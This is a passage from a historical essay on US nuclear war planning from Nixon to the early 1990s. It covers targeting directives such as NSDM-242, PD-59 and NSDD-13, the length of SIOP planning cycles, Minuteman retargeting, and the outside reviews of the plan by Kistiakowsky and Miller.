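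The argument from alternatives is the more convincing of the two because it does not require a confident prediction about Soviet behaviour. But it is a stronger case for having small options ready for a war that has already become nuclear than for using them first. A president who used them first would be taking the risk of escalation himself, and the working group explicitly included limited first use among the possibilities.

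American preparations could also have made it hard for Soviet leaders to see that an attack was limited. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs assumed that the United States would put its forces on full alert to deter a larger Soviet response before carrying out any limited option. Soviet leaders would then have had to recognise a few explosions as a limited attack while the whole American force stood ready to launch.

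### What the planners produced

Kissinger thought many of the first options were "too timid", according to a 1974 Pentagon memorandum. He believed an attack needed a decisive military effect and that "too mild a nuclear option" might persuade the enemy to carry on or to respond in kind. FAS treats this as an early doubt that he overcame before recommending the policy to Nixon. But the State Department's published collection places the memorandum after NSDM-242, so he was more likely reacting to options drawn up under the new directive. Burr's "Is This the Best They Can Do?" examines the episode.

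It was difficult to address both Kissinger's complaint and Meyer's doubt, because an attack had to be large enough to stop an army but small enough for Moscow to see it as restrained. No one could show that any attack would meet both conditions.

Some of the delay came from the reluctance of Pentagon planners, who stalled and questioned whether civilians should be involved in targeting at all. The United States had nearly 8,000 weapons deployed in 1974, so the planners were not short of them. By mid-1975 Kissinger was telling arms control experts that "the SIOP is still the same" and that Omaha had gained only "some theoretical planning capability".

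SIOP-5, the first plan under the new guidance, took effect in early 1976. Burr found that it still consisted mainly of large attacks that were useless for sending a signal. The new emphasis on recovery targets had complicated planning without making the largest attacks much less deadly. According to Brown's report, expected Soviet deaths fell by only about two percent, because the political, economic and military institutions were located where people lived. Some members of the NSSM 169 group had predicted this.

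The Alexander Hamilton Society gives a more favourable account, saying that SIOP-5 allowed limited attacks that spared population centres. Distinguishing the SIOP from the commands' own plans makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. By 1977 the Joint Chiefs had approved a list of limited options, but these belonged to the commands, and their targets and exact sizes are still secret. Burr reports that American war plans later included truly small attacks. When he wrote, during George W. Bush's presidency, these ranged from 2 to 120 weapons.

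When Carter's staff asked about limited options in 1977, the Joint Chiefs replied on 9 May that NSDM-242 was sound and that Carter should keep it. But they wrote that planners had designed the options mainly to support a military campaign in a particular region, and that only "some" might serve a political purpose. Brown explained that this was because officers had well-developed ways of measuring military damage, but nobody had useful criteria for judging whether an attack would persuade an enemy to negotiate.

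In August Brown told Carter that the government had never fully carried out several of the directive's tasks, which covered crisis management, public statements of policy, political advice to military planners, and the president's review of the finished plans. Brzezinski added that exercises required by the directive "never took place". The Joint Chiefs and Brown's office had since run war simulations set in the Middle East and northeast Asia, but Brown reported that there was still no acceptable way for the president, his advisers and the commanders to work together during a limited war.

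Brzezinski also thought the procedure for limited war was "not very realistic", because the Soviet Union preferred to attack command centres at the start of a conflict. The United States planned to spare Soviet leaders so they could negotiate, but it might lose its own means of negotiating in the first exchange. He told Carter that the United States had a doctrine "but with only part of the capability to implement it".

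Brown recommended keeping NSDM-242 for the time being, partly because a new policy would take two years or more to become a new SIOP. NSDM-242 remained in force until Carter replaced it with PD-59 in July 1980.

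## Carter's and Reagan's guidance for a long nuclear war

Nixon's limited options were meant to stop a nuclear war early. Carter's officials also wanted to prepare for a war in which the two sides might exchange strikes for weeks or months. They called their approach the countervailing strategy. They aimed to deter Soviet leaders by convincing them that they could not achieve their goals in a war.

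The countervailing strategy required far more knowledge of Soviet thinking than McNamara's assured destruction had. To deny Soviet leaders their aims, American officials had to know what those aims were and which forces and institutions served them.

### The Nuclear Targeting Policy Review

In August 1977 Carter asked for a review of nuclear targeting, which Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, directed for the Pentagon. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown sent Carter the results in November 1978 with a covering memorandum, *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (Brown, 1978). Its theme was that American plans should make a Soviet victory "as seen through Soviet eyes" as improbable as possible.

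Sloss's group relied on what it called a fairly broad consensus among American intelligence agencies and specialists on the Soviet Union that the Soviets seriously planned to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. Winning meant having the forces to dominate the world afterwards. The group's main evidence was Soviet war planning and civil defence. It accepted that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war, and admitted that "we are not sure what deters the Soviets".

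The existing plans were poorly suited to denying the Soviet Union a victory. They gave the highest priority to impeding Soviet recovery, but the group had no confidence that a massive exchange would delay Soviet recovery longer than America's. The targets among Soviet conventional forces were all fixed installations, so with some warning the troops would have left and many of the weapons would have hit empty barracks. The reserve force was aimed mainly at low-priority economic targets, and neither the force nor its communications could last the weeks or months a president might need them.

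The group also called the targeting of China out of date. Planners had to assign at least one weapon to an industrial facility in each of the 125 largest Chinese urban areas, although more than half of the country's industry was in 25 cities. The group proposed taking China out of the SIOP and targeting it with separate options and the reserve.

To give the president more choice, the group wanted planners to divide the Soviet targets into building blocks, small sets of one kind of target that he could attack separately or together. Brown warned that planners probably could not combine the blocks arbitrarily, because the attacks would affect one another. The Joint Chiefs had made a similar point about SIOP-62.

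The review offered four alternatives to existing policy, all of which kept some capability for assured destruction.

| Alternative | Main change | Objection noted in the review |
|---|---|---|
| a | Keep the threat to industry as the basis of deterrence, but make plans more flexible and forces longer-lasting | Unnecessary, provocative and costly |
| b | Concentrate on denying the Soviet Union a favourable outcome, and hold back attacks on cities | Might weaken deterrence by suggesting that the United States was readier to fight a nuclear war |
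| c | Add a better ability to limit damage to the United States, including stronger defences | Destabilising, expensive and hardly feasible, since the Soviet Union could respond |
| d | Rely more on assured destruction | Would leave few options if deterrence failed and worry the allies |

Brown recommended at least alternative b, with some movement towards c if the budget allowed.

### Brown, Brzezinski and Odom

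The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes a White House meeting on the review in April 1979. Brown said he was not urging a big change and stressed that adequate plans for an all-out war were needed. Brzezinski thought an all-out war was more likely if the United States could not fight any other kind.

Brzezinski and Brown, the strategy's two main sponsors, also disagreed about what most deterred Soviet leaders, even though the strategy depended on a theory of what those leaders valued. Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Brown did not.

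William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted the largest change. *The Targeting Study* (Odom, 1979) compared American planning to that of 1914, because the United States had one big, irreversible war plan that could not serve any conceivable aim. Odom thought targeting 70 percent of the Soviet capacity for economic recovery repeated Napoleon's mistake of taking Moscow instead of pursuing the Russian army. Breaking the SIOP into smaller pieces might not help, since the pieces could still miss the Soviet forces. He would have liked to abolish the SIOP, but when he redrafted Brown's version of the new directive in March 1980, he kept a section on prepared options so as not to "shock the SIOP people and SAC".

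Odom also wanted to keep the State Department out of military planning. He argued that the Secretary of State was unelected and had no legal authority to give the military political guidance. He thought the president should give it himself, through exercises called Ivory Item. Carter had joined a conference call about a simulated surprise attack in the first of these exercises to involve a president, which the National Security Archive (2024) dates to October 1977. The review, by contrast, had recommended that selected State Department officials take part in planning limited options, because decisions about such attacks would be highly political.

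Vance and his deputy, Warren Christopher, attended meetings on targeting in 1979, and both questioned the need for a directive. In March 1980 Brzezinski ruled out further consultation between departments. When Carter signed PD-59 on 25 July, he sent copies only to Brown and the vice president. Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, learned about it from the newspapers in August. The White House had not consulted Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, or shown him the directive, although the policy was based on Soviet thinking.

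### What PD-59 required

The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the text of *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, complete except for one line. The directive begins with the aim that an adversary should see that no plausible outcome of a war would be a victory for him. If deterrence failed, American forces had to fight successfully enough that "the adversary would not achieve his war aims" and would lose more than he gained. The United States would try to end the war on acceptable terms that were "as favorable as practical".

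The clause on prepared options kept the SIOP and required the plan's attacks to work even after a Soviet surprise attack designed to do the most damage to American forces. The president should be able to choose parts of the plan in sequence, but only "to the extent that survival of C3 [command, control and communications] allows." Planners also had to prepare smaller attacks for specific contingencies.

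Under another clause, the United States would not rely on launching its missiles on warning of an attack, but the president would have the option. Brown wanted the option because land-based missiles were becoming vulnerable. Odom and his colleague Jasper Welch objected that it was "operationally a very dangerous thing", but Brown prevailed.

The clause on flexibility was closest to Odom's ideas. It required the ability to write new plans during a war, using the latest intelligence, when none of the prepared options fitted. Every command with nuclear weapons and the government in Washington needed staff for this. The new plans would combine long-range nuclear weapons with regional nuclear weapons and conventional forces.

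Carter also wanted the option of aiming the first response mainly at "military and control targets". The military targets included nuclear forces, command and intelligence systems, all other forces, stationary or mobile, and industry that directly supported military operations. For the political control system and industry in general, planners had to prepare attacks that the president could order at once or hold back for a long time. The same section required "extensive and effective coverage" of every category. PD-59 therefore gave the president more control over the sequence of attacks without giving planners a reason to drop any category.

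The remaining clauses set out what the forces would need to fight this way. A substantial reserve had to survive and stay usable for a prolonged period, and Carter ordered it enlarged over the next two years. The directive treated durable command and intelligence systems as no less important to stability than the size of the arsenals. The president and the Secretary of Defense would take part in at least two exercises a year, and the president would receive an annual report on how flexible the plans were.

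### Look, shoot, look

Officials called the new way of fighting "look-shoot-look". Reconnaissance systems would find a target, such as a Soviet army unit on the move. A staff would choose a weapon and plan the strike within minutes or hours. The same systems would then show what the strike had done and what to attack next. During an exercise, Brown had tried this by "chasing" conventional forces in Eastern Europe and Korea with strategic weapons.

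Odom thought a war fought this way might escalate slowly. National leaders would realise how vulnerable they were and how few weapons they had left, so they would not waste those weapons on non-military targets. "Days and weeks" would pass while they searched for targets worth attacking. Brown doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited.

Odom's forecast assumed that leaders would be able to see the battlefield and give orders. The Joint Chiefs had already given senior officials reason to doubt this, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979). At that meeting, on 25 April, briefers said a Soviet attack could quickly (the exact time is still secret) destroy every major part of the command system except SAC's airborne command post and its post-attack communications system. They also found it "very uncertain" that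 an order from the president's airborne command post would reach the missile submarines.

Submarines were obvious candidates for a reserve that had to survive for weeks because the Soviet Union had difficulty finding them, but the president could not count on being able to communicate with them. The briefers thought some fairly simple and inexpensive changes would help. Burr (2012), in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, cites a report that found a president could try to escape an attack or try to command the forces, but not both.

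### "Prevail"

Reagan replaced PD-59 with NSDD-13, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. The National Security Archive dates it to October 1981, while GAO dates it to November. It takes much of its language from PD-59 but has a more ambitious aim.

| Subject | PD-59 | NSDD-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim if war came | The adversary "would not achieve his war aims" | The United States and its allies "must prevail" |
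| End of the war | Acceptable terms, "as favorable as practical" | Earliest end, on terms "favorable to the United States" |
| Length of the war | "Protracted conflict" | "Indefinite duration" |
| Targets | Categories without a ranking | A general order of priority |
| Soviet political leadership | Ready for a prompt or a delayed attack | Second in priority for weapons, but in options that the president could hold back for a long time |

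The two aims differ in principle. If a war ruined both countries and left the Soviet army unable to hold Western Europe, the Soviet Union would probably have failed to achieve its goals, but the United States would hardly have prevailed. To prevail, the United States would have to come out ahead, so the forces it needed would depend on what the Soviet Union had left.

Planners in Omaha could do little with this difference, because neither directive defined success or specified a level of damage. Both required them to cover nearly the same targets, limit the damage around those targets and keep a reserve. In 1960 "prevail" had affected the size of SIOP-62 because Study 2009 had attached a level of destruction to the word, which Reagan's directive did not do.

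NSDD-13's order of priority was more useful to a war planner than the word "prevail". It put nuclear forces first, leadership second and other military forces third, so if weapons ran short, the planner would target command bunkers before armies. PD-59 had not ranked these targets. The word "prevail" probably mattered more to officials buying weapons, since they could argue that almost any improvement would help the United States do so.

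### Employment guidance and the public argument

Brown had issued a new NUWEP on 24 October 1980, days before Carter lost the election. Like PD-59, it called for reserves, regular exercises and the ability to draw up new plans at short notice. It also adopted the building blocks. Reagan's officials then replaced it.

The National Security Archive calls the replacement NUWEP-82, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2019) reports that Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger issued a new employment policy in July 1983. These may be two versions, or one document that took a long time to finish. According to DIA, the 1983 policy drew on a 1982 study by one of its analysts, William Lee, of the damage criteria for denying the Soviet Union its war aims. DIA claims that this study made a controlled nuclear war technically possible. Damage criteria could help planners choose targets,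 but controlling a nuclear war would also require the president to stay in contact with his forces.

In March 1982 Weinberger signed a 125-page Defense Guidance for the next five-year budget plan. Richard Halloran revealed its contents in the *New York Times* that May. His later article *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) lists its six nuclear objectives, which included denying the Soviet Union a military victory and limiting damage to the United States. The guidance also required a permanent reserve of nuclear weapons, so that the country would never come out of a nuclear war without any while an enemy still had some. On 20 May 1982 Reagan signed NSDD-32, which called for the ability to "sustain protracted nuclear conflict".

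A month earlier, Reagan had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Weinberger tried to reconcile this with the guidance by saying that a nuclear war could have no winners, but that the United States had to show its forces could survive repeated Soviet attacks and still respond. He also said that a Secretary of Defense who planned not to prevail deserved impeachment. His argument about survivable forces was consistent with Reagan's statement, but it justified the aim of PD-59 better than it justified the word "prevail".

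General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw little chance that a nuclear war would be limited or protracted. He warned that trying to do everything needed for a long one could become a "bottomless pit".

### The plan Reagan had in 1982

On 26 February 1982, a few months after signing NSDD-13, Reagan received his first full briefing on the SIOP. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* reconstructs the briefing from an outline prepared beforehand, which the briefers may not have followed exactly. The outline mentions building blocks, a secure reserve, two classes of smaller attack, and separate options for China and North Korea. On paper, the planners had adopted much of what Sloss's group recommended.

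Reagan could have ordered the smaller attacks only if the forces had been readied in advance. After a surprise attack, he would have had the major attack options, an option to launch while under attack, and the option to spare certain countries or cities. Some of these choices were not real. Frank Miller, the Pentagon official who later helped change the plans, found that the JSTPS had defined "city" in a way that meant every city would be destroyed even if the president ordered cities spared. The planners also regarded launching under attack as a military decision, and it had become virtually automatic. Miller wrote that Soviet leaders could not have told a "limited" American option from a major attack.

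Less than a week later, the Pentagon held an exercise called Ivy League in which former Secretary of State William Rogers played the president. According to press accounts, the hotline to Moscow failed. A massive Soviet attack then killed the president in Washington, and his successor ordered an attack from the SIOP. The full scenario is still secret, but the reported events were close to the all-out war that PD-59 was meant to avoid.

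Some of the guidance changed forces and plans during the 1980s. Reagan spent billions of dollars on command and communications, and in September 1982 he approved arrangements to disperse and hide his possible successors in a crisis. Later in the decade, he had a real option to launch under attack. The war plan gained truly limited options in the late 1980s, after Weinberger insisted on them.

Odom later wrote that NSDD-13 kept the general direction of PD-59 with less understanding of what was needed, and that "little or nothing of consequence" was done to carry it out. He was judging how his successors had treated his own work. His verdict does not fit the spending on communications, though it fits the early war plans better. The staffs, sensors and communications needed for look-shoot-look did not exist when Carter ordered it, while the JSTPS already knew how to prepare large attacks on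 fixed targets.

### Did Soviet leaders believe in victory?

Defenders of the countervailing strategy argued that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed. If those leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, a threat that seemed overwhelming to Americans might not deter them, especially in a severe crisis. Sloss's group thought it was enough for Soviet leaders to believe that a successful American response was reasonably likely. The group did not claim that escalation could reliably be controlled or that the United States could win. Payne and Costlow (2023) argue in *Back to the Future* that later administrations of both parties accepted the direction set under Nixon, and that PD-59 and NSDD-13 extended it. This continuity shows that officials found the approach useful, but not that they were right about the Soviet Union.

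Shulman thought the government was relying too much on Soviet military writing. He pointed out that a Soviet analyst reading American military writing could easily conclude that the United States believed in victory too. Even if the Soviet Union did have such a doctrine, imitating it might make matters worse. Threatening Soviet leaders and their command system would make those leaders feel more vulnerable in a crisis. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to stop the war if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. Both directives allowed the president to hold back attacks on the political leadership, which partly answered Stone's question, but Soviet leaders could not know in advance whether he would.

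The political scientist Robert Jervis argued more broadly in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that the strategy treated nuclear war too much like conventional war. When neither side can protect its cities, a battlefield advantage does not protect either from destruction. On this view, the risk of losing their cities would deter Soviet leaders whether or not American weapons could stop their army.

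Evidence collected after the Cold War mostly supports Shulman. According to the National Security Archive, a 1995 study by John Hines and colleagues found that Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win a nuclear war. They had "no working definition of victory" and little confidence that their country would survive. American officials did not have this evidence in 1978. They could see Soviet missiles and shelters, but these did not show that Soviet leaders expected to win.

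Soviet leaders also feared that the United States would strike first. Early in Reagan's presidency they began Operation RYAN, an intelligence effort to detect American preparations for an attack, and their fears grew during NATO exercises in the autumn of 1983. The targeting directives were only one possible cause, alongside new weapons, military exercises and bad relations. But if Soviet leaders already doubted that they could win, threatening to deny them victory added little to deterrence, and the emphasis on attacking their command system gave them another reason to fear a first strike.

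## How long planning took, and the push for rapid retargeting

Carter's 1980 directive called for staffs that could write new attack plans during a war. In peacetime this work was slow. The planners in Omaha had rushed out the first SIOP in less than four months, but later versions took between eight months and about two years.

### From guidance to a loaded weapon

For SIOP-63, nearly eight months passed between the arrival of the guidance and the Joint Chiefs' approval of the plan. The staff spent about two of those months working out what the guidance meant and more than three matching weapons to targets. Planning individual flights and resolving timing conflicts took most of the rest.

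Few of these steps could start early. Planners needed aiming points before they could choose weapons, targets before they could route bombers, and routes before they could set arrival times. The United States Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which succeeded SAC in June 1992, still described the work as basically sequential in its requirements for a new planning system, with each step complete or nearly complete before the next began (USSTRATCOM, 1994).

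By the end of the Cold War, the planning cycle was much longer. GAO put it at about 18 months, and *Nuclear Futures* (Kristensen 1998) put it at 14 to 18 months.

Even a small addition could affect much of the plan, partly because of a planners' rule called "attack option purity". Under this rule, as GAO describes it, all the targets of one bomber or missile had to belong to the same option. A Minuteman III missile, for example, could carry three warheads, so a planner who wanted one of them for a new option had to move all three and then find other weapons for the targets the missile had covered.

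A new plan took effect every October, so the staff were preparing two plans at once for about half of each year. They also made minor changes to the plan in force. Larger changes in forces, targets or guidance had to wait for the next plan, because Pentagon officials thought that adding them could make the current one "unworkable". If the staff could not fit new guidance into the plan they were preparing either, the guidance might wait up to a year for the next cycle to start. The resulting plan would then take effect as much as 30 months after the guidance, more than half a presidential term.

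### What presidents inherited

SIOP-62 was the only nuclear war plan Kennedy had for his first 18 months in office. The guidance for new options reached the planning staff in Omaha thirteen days after Khrushchev withdrew his deadline over Berlin. If Kennedy had wanted a small attack during the crisis, the staff would have had to improvise it.

Seven years passed between Nixon's first briefing on the SIOP and the first plan written under his directive, and he had resigned by then. Officials in Washington argued for about five of those years, and the planners took about two.

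Carter signed PD-59 six months before he left office, so Reagan was the first president who could use a plan based on it. Reagan signed his own directive in the autumn of 1981. On an 18-month cycle, the planners could not have finished a plan based on that directive before spring 1983, more than two years after he took office. Kristensen describes a four-year administration as very short compared with a nuclear bureaucrat's career.

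As the Cold War ended, planners had trouble keeping up with events. In January 1991 Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney issued the guidance for SIOP-93. While the staff worked on the plan, George H. W. Bush took the bombers and the older Minuteman II missiles off alert, which forced further changes. The staff rushed the plan into effect on 1 June 1992, four months early, and that month Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed on new cuts in nuclear weapons.

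The next plan, SIOP-94, had far fewer targets but still took nearly 17 months. It was finished in spring 1993, so work probably began around the end of 1991, before the agreement it had to reflect was reached. Planning time fell only slightly, which suggests that the length of the target list was not the main reason planning was slow.

### Changing a missile's target

The military first tried to speed up the last step, putting the data into the weapon. According to *ICBM Command and Control*, a history by Air Force officer Adkins, the first Minuteman missile had to point in a particular direction for its guidance to be accurate. To retarget it, technicians had to rotate both the missile in its silo and the instrument that aligned it.

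Adkins says the Minuteman II's targets could be changed remotely. But *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman history website, says technicians still had to load new target tapes at each silo until the Air Force introduced the Command Data Buffer. Both could be right if crews could remotely switch between stored targets but not add new ones.

In 1973, the Air Force began installing the Command Data Buffer, which let crews send new target data to a Minuteman III by cable. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, an enthusiast's account, this took 25 minutes per missile. Each squadron of 50 missiles could change only one at a time, but the squadrons could work in parallel, and the Air Force estimated that it could retarget all 500 missiles in 20.5 hours. Fifty changes of 25 minutes each would take just under 21 hours, which is consistent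 with that estimate.

The time needed to retarget missiles for a small attack therefore depended on how many were in the same squadron. Ten missiles in ten different squadrons could have new targets in 25 minutes, but ten in the same squadron would need more than four hours.

The designers gave up some speed for safety. While one launch control centre sent the data, a second checked it, and any mismatch stopped the change until the crews had investigated. The Air Force also encrypted the link, which slowed it.

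In the 1980s the Air Force began developing a replacement, Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT), at a cost of $632 million. One purpose was to let crews retarget missiles against the Soviet Union's new mobile missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, which could move after planners had chosen aiming points for them. REACT entered service in the mid-1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It combined communications, missile control and retargeting in one console and automated more of the work. But the data still travelled over cables from the early 1960s, at 1.3 kilobits per second. Adkins thought a dramatic improvement would require a new network, and by one estimate, replacing the cable would cost about $2 billion.

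He also describes a later proposal for fibre-optic cable, which could send new targets to an entire missile wing in a fraction of a second. The Air Force could then have run each squadron from one control centre instead of five. But the squadron would have had no second centre to check the data, so the Air Force would have needed another safeguard.

None of this equipment shortened the planning that came before. A planner still had to choose the new target, make sure the explosion would not destroy another American weapon, and decide what to do about the old target.

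### The "living SIOP"

In December 1992 General George Lee Butler, USSTRATCOM's first commander, set up a group of ten people to redesign the Strategic War Planning System, the computers and software behind the SIOP. The system dated from the 1960s and had grown to about 20 million lines of code. According to Kristensen, a study in March 1992 had found that key programs for processing target data could not handle places south of the equator.

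The group finished in October 1993. It proposed a "living SIOP", which planners would keep up to date instead of rebuilding every year. The plan would have a stable core of weapon assignments. Small changes to the target list would need only routine maintenance, and larger changes in the forces would need a revision. Only new guidance would require the full planning process, which the group also redesigned.

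USSTRATCOM put the idea into effect on 1 April 1994. Kristensen writes that it reduced the time for a complete overhaul to six months, but in the 1990s this was probably still a goal. In December 1994 USSTRATCOM noted that the full savings would not come until it had replaced the software, computers and database. *J5 Warfighting Vision*, a 1996 USSTRATCOM briefing note by Lieutenant Colonel Dick Duncan, still listed a 66 percent cut in planning time as a future benefit. Taking 66 percent off 18 months leaves about six, so Duncan and Kristensen were probably citing the same forecast. USSTRATCOM did not expect to complete the new system until 2003.

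Duncan also warned that the change was high-risk. For a time, planners would have to maintain one SIOP on the old system while building the next on the new one. USSTRATCOM had already cut staff because it expected the savings, and it could not get those people back if the project ran late.

### New options during a crisis

The living SIOP was mainly a way to keep the large plan current. USSTRATCOM developed "adaptive planning" for crises nobody had foreseen. Planners would quickly prepare a limited attack with weapons otherwise assigned to the SIOP. Butler said in 1993 that they would start with generic targets instead of specific enemies and scenarios, and would prepare both nuclear and conventional responses.

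The Air Force's Rome Laboratory worked on software meant to let planners produce "critical nuclear options" within days instead of months, and revise limited options in the SIOP in less than 30 minutes. An earlier research project had aimed to generate a whole SIOP in under 24 hours and retarget weapons against up to 1,000 mobile targets a day. Kristensen does not report that anyone had met these goals.

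| Task | Earlier method or time | Faster time | Status of the faster time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one Minuteman III a new target | A visit to the silo | 25 minutes | Reported for the equipment introduced from 1973 |
| Retarget all 500 Minuteman IIIs | A visit to every silo | 20.5 hours | Air Force estimate |
| Prepare a new "critical nuclear option" | Months | Days | Research goal in 1998 |
| Revise a limited option in the SIOP | Not stated | Less than 30 minutes | Research goal in 1998 |
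| Rebuild the whole SIOP | 14 to 18 months | About 6 months | Forecast in the mid-1990s |

These times also cover different parts of the work. USSTRATCOM measured a full plan from the arrival of the final guidance until the data was ready to load into the weapons. For adaptive planning, it measured only until the staff completed a plan. It did not count the time for any software or database changes the staff had to make first, or for leaders to approve the plan, messages to reach the forces, and crews to prepare their missions. A president who heard that an option would take an hour could therefore have to wait much longer to use it.

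### Did speed give leaders more control?

USSTRATCOM argued that faster planning would let national leaders develop timely options anywhere in the world and respond more flexibly. Admiral Richard Mies, who later commanded USSTRATCOM, said in 1998 that the United States planned a range of options so that it would not be limited to an "all or nothing" response. His argument supports having several options, but planners need not produce them quickly. Speed matters when none of the prepared options fits the crisis, as Kennedy might have found in the Berlin crisis.

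The National Academy of Sciences recommended adaptive planning for another reason, to make the SIOP less rigid. It also recommended that the United States promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Under these proposals, planners would be able to respond quickly, but a president would use their plans only after another country had used nuclear weapons.

Kristensen objected that adaptive planning itself made a broader role for nuclear weapons possible. If planners could quickly design a small attack with less damage around the target, a president might consider using it against a country with chemical or biological weapons. He thought this gave nuclear deterrence "an aura of acceptability". Kissinger's committee had similarly warned in 1972 that small options might be more tempting to use.

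Kristensen's own chronology complicates his argument. Cheney told planners in January 1991 to prepare for attacks on countries developing such weapons, almost two years before Butler's group began its work. Faster planning therefore did not create the policy, although it removed a practical obstacle to carrying it out. Butler had promoted a method that could be used to plan nuclear responses to chemical or biological attacks, but he later called such a response an "outmoded idea".

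Faster planning also left less time to check the plan. In a crisis, the officials who normally received briefings during and after the planning might have only minutes to examine an attack plan they had never seen. Admiral Burke had warned in 1960 that the Joint Chiefs would find it hard to check a plan written by another staff, especially in a hurry. USSTRATCOM's requirements also left planners to judge which measures of a plan's quality mattered most in a given situation, and leaders with no time for their own analysis would have to rely on that judgement.

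Slow planning did not guarantee a careful review either. The plans of the early 1980s took much longer to write than SIOP-62, but the planners' definition of "city" still made the option to spare cities meaningless. Extra time helped only if someone outside the planning staff could see the details and used the time to check them.

The case for speed is therefore stronger for rebuilding the whole plan than for inventing an attack during a crisis. With a six-month cycle, a new president could have a plan based on his own guidance within his first year, and his officials would still have months to check the plan against that guidance. An option written in 30 minutes might give him a choice he would otherwise lack, but he would have to trust the planners about what it would do.

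## The outside reviews of 1960 and 1989–1991

Twice during the Cold War, officials from outside the planning staff examined how the planners had built the SIOP. Eisenhower's science adviser went to Omaha in November 1960, and a small Pentagon office went through the target list between 1989 and 1991. The studies in between, such as Sloss's review for Carter, were mainly about what the guidance should be.

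### Kistiakowsky in Omaha

George Kistiakowsky was a chemist who had helped build the first atomic bombs. He took with him George Rathjens, from his staff, and Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence. According to Burr, Eisenhower had signed a letter that gave Kistiakowsky "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense". General Power and his planners cooperated only because of it.

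The visit took place about a month before Gates and the Joint Chiefs were due to approve the plan. The visitors could not check thousands of installations one by one in three days, so they concentrated on the planners' rules.

Apart from the weak calculations, Kistiakowsky's main concern was that the damage criteria might "result in overkill" and create unjustified demands for more forces. The planners used the same target list for a first strike and for retaliation, so the plan could send five weapons against a bomber base even after a Soviet attack, when many of the bombers would already have left. Kistiakowsky thought this was excessive. Like Burke, he questioned counting only blast damage, and he used the destruction of Hiroshima to argue that the criteria were unrealistic.

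He also doubted that a first strike needed the follow-on force. The alert force alone would cause destruction "so extensive" that the later weapons might add nothing useful. Leaving them out would have removed almost half of the plan's weapons.

Kistiakowsky still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect, calling it the "best that could be expected under the circumstances". The advice was defensible, because without the plan the commands would have gone on planning separate strikes, often against the same targets. But it also meant that the government would approve the plan before dealing with its faults.

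### Eisenhower's reaction and the Air Force's reply

Kistiakowsky briefed Eisenhower in late November. Eisenhower later told his naval aide that the number of targets, the duplication and the overkill "[frightened] the devil out of me", and that he wanted to "get this thing right down to the deterrence". The evidence for these famous remarks is indirect. The aide repeated them to Burke by telephone, and David Rosenberg cited the record of the call in his 1983 article. When some of Burke's papers were briefly reopened in 1997, the Navy's archive could no longer find the record.

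Eisenhower nevertheless let the plan go ahead a few days later. Burr thinks it was too late for him to change course, since he had less than two months left in office. But Eisenhower had asked in August for any remaining disagreements to come back to him. He could have used Kistiakowsky's report to demand specific changes, such as lower damage criteria or a first strike without the follow-on force, though Burr doesn't mention him doing so.

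Instead, Eisenhower sent the report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs and the planning staff for comment on 20 January 1961, his last day in office. This let the officers Kistiakowsky had criticised judge his criticisms. Burke had objected to a similar arrangement in December. He and the other commanders generally agreed that a group in Washington should war-game the plan, because having the planning staff do it "smacks of their inspecting themselves".

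General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, replied on 17 March. Censors have removed much of his memorandum, but Burr concludes that White avoided Kistiakowsky's major criticisms. White objected that an attachment to the report contained a "misleading" comparison between SIOP-62 and Study 2009. The Joint Staff considered the error "minor" and unlikely to disturb the Secretary of Defense, and advised the chiefs to wait for the planning staff's comments. The planning staff finished its comments in June, two months after SIOP-62 took effect, and they were still secret in 2004.

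### How Miller got to see the plan

Franklin Miller, a civilian, worked on nuclear targeting in the office of the Secretary of Defense from the mid-1980s. Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb* gives the fullest account of his work, and Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!* condenses the book. Miller had read the directives on limited options and suspected that the plan did not follow them. A source named Ohlert confirmed to him that the planners in Omaha ignored the directives. They had thoroughly prepared and rehearsed only the largest attack.

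The targeting data showed how the option to spare cities had lost its meaning. The option covered only 24 urban areas, so the forces would still hit many other large cities. The planners also drew each of the 24 areas as a circle containing 95 percent of the city's residents, and they could still target the factories and government buildings that often stood outside it.

The smallest "limited" attack launched nearly 1,000 missiles. An intelligence analyst told Miller that Soviet warning systems could track only about 200 objects, so 200 missiles would look the same as 2,000. Each limited attack also included bombers, because the commanders of every type of force had demanded a part. The bombs would have fallen hours after the missiles, making the attack look like a continuing campaign.

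Miller got his chance to examine the whole plan in 1989, when Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense, asked him to sit in on a SIOP briefing. *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (2022) reports that the briefing listed 725 nuclear weapons for the Soviet transport network and did not mention limited options. Cheney asked why there were so many weapons, and the SAC general promised him an answer but never gave one. Cheney then sent Miller to Omaha to review the plan thoroughly.

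Cheney's order gave Miller authority, but he still had to find out how the planners worked. A lieutenant colonel on loan from the planning staff, whom some suspected of being there to watch Miller, gave him a copy of the "Blue Book". This manual contained the formulas and assumptions the planners used to match weapons to targets. Miller and his colleague Gil Klinger could now ask, for each target, whether the guidance required destroying it and how many weapons that would take.

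### What the reviewers found

| Target | Weapons | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet transport network | 725 | The planners had chosen rail yards above a set capacity and rail bridges above a set length, even if the military did not use them. They had not targeted road bridges at all. |
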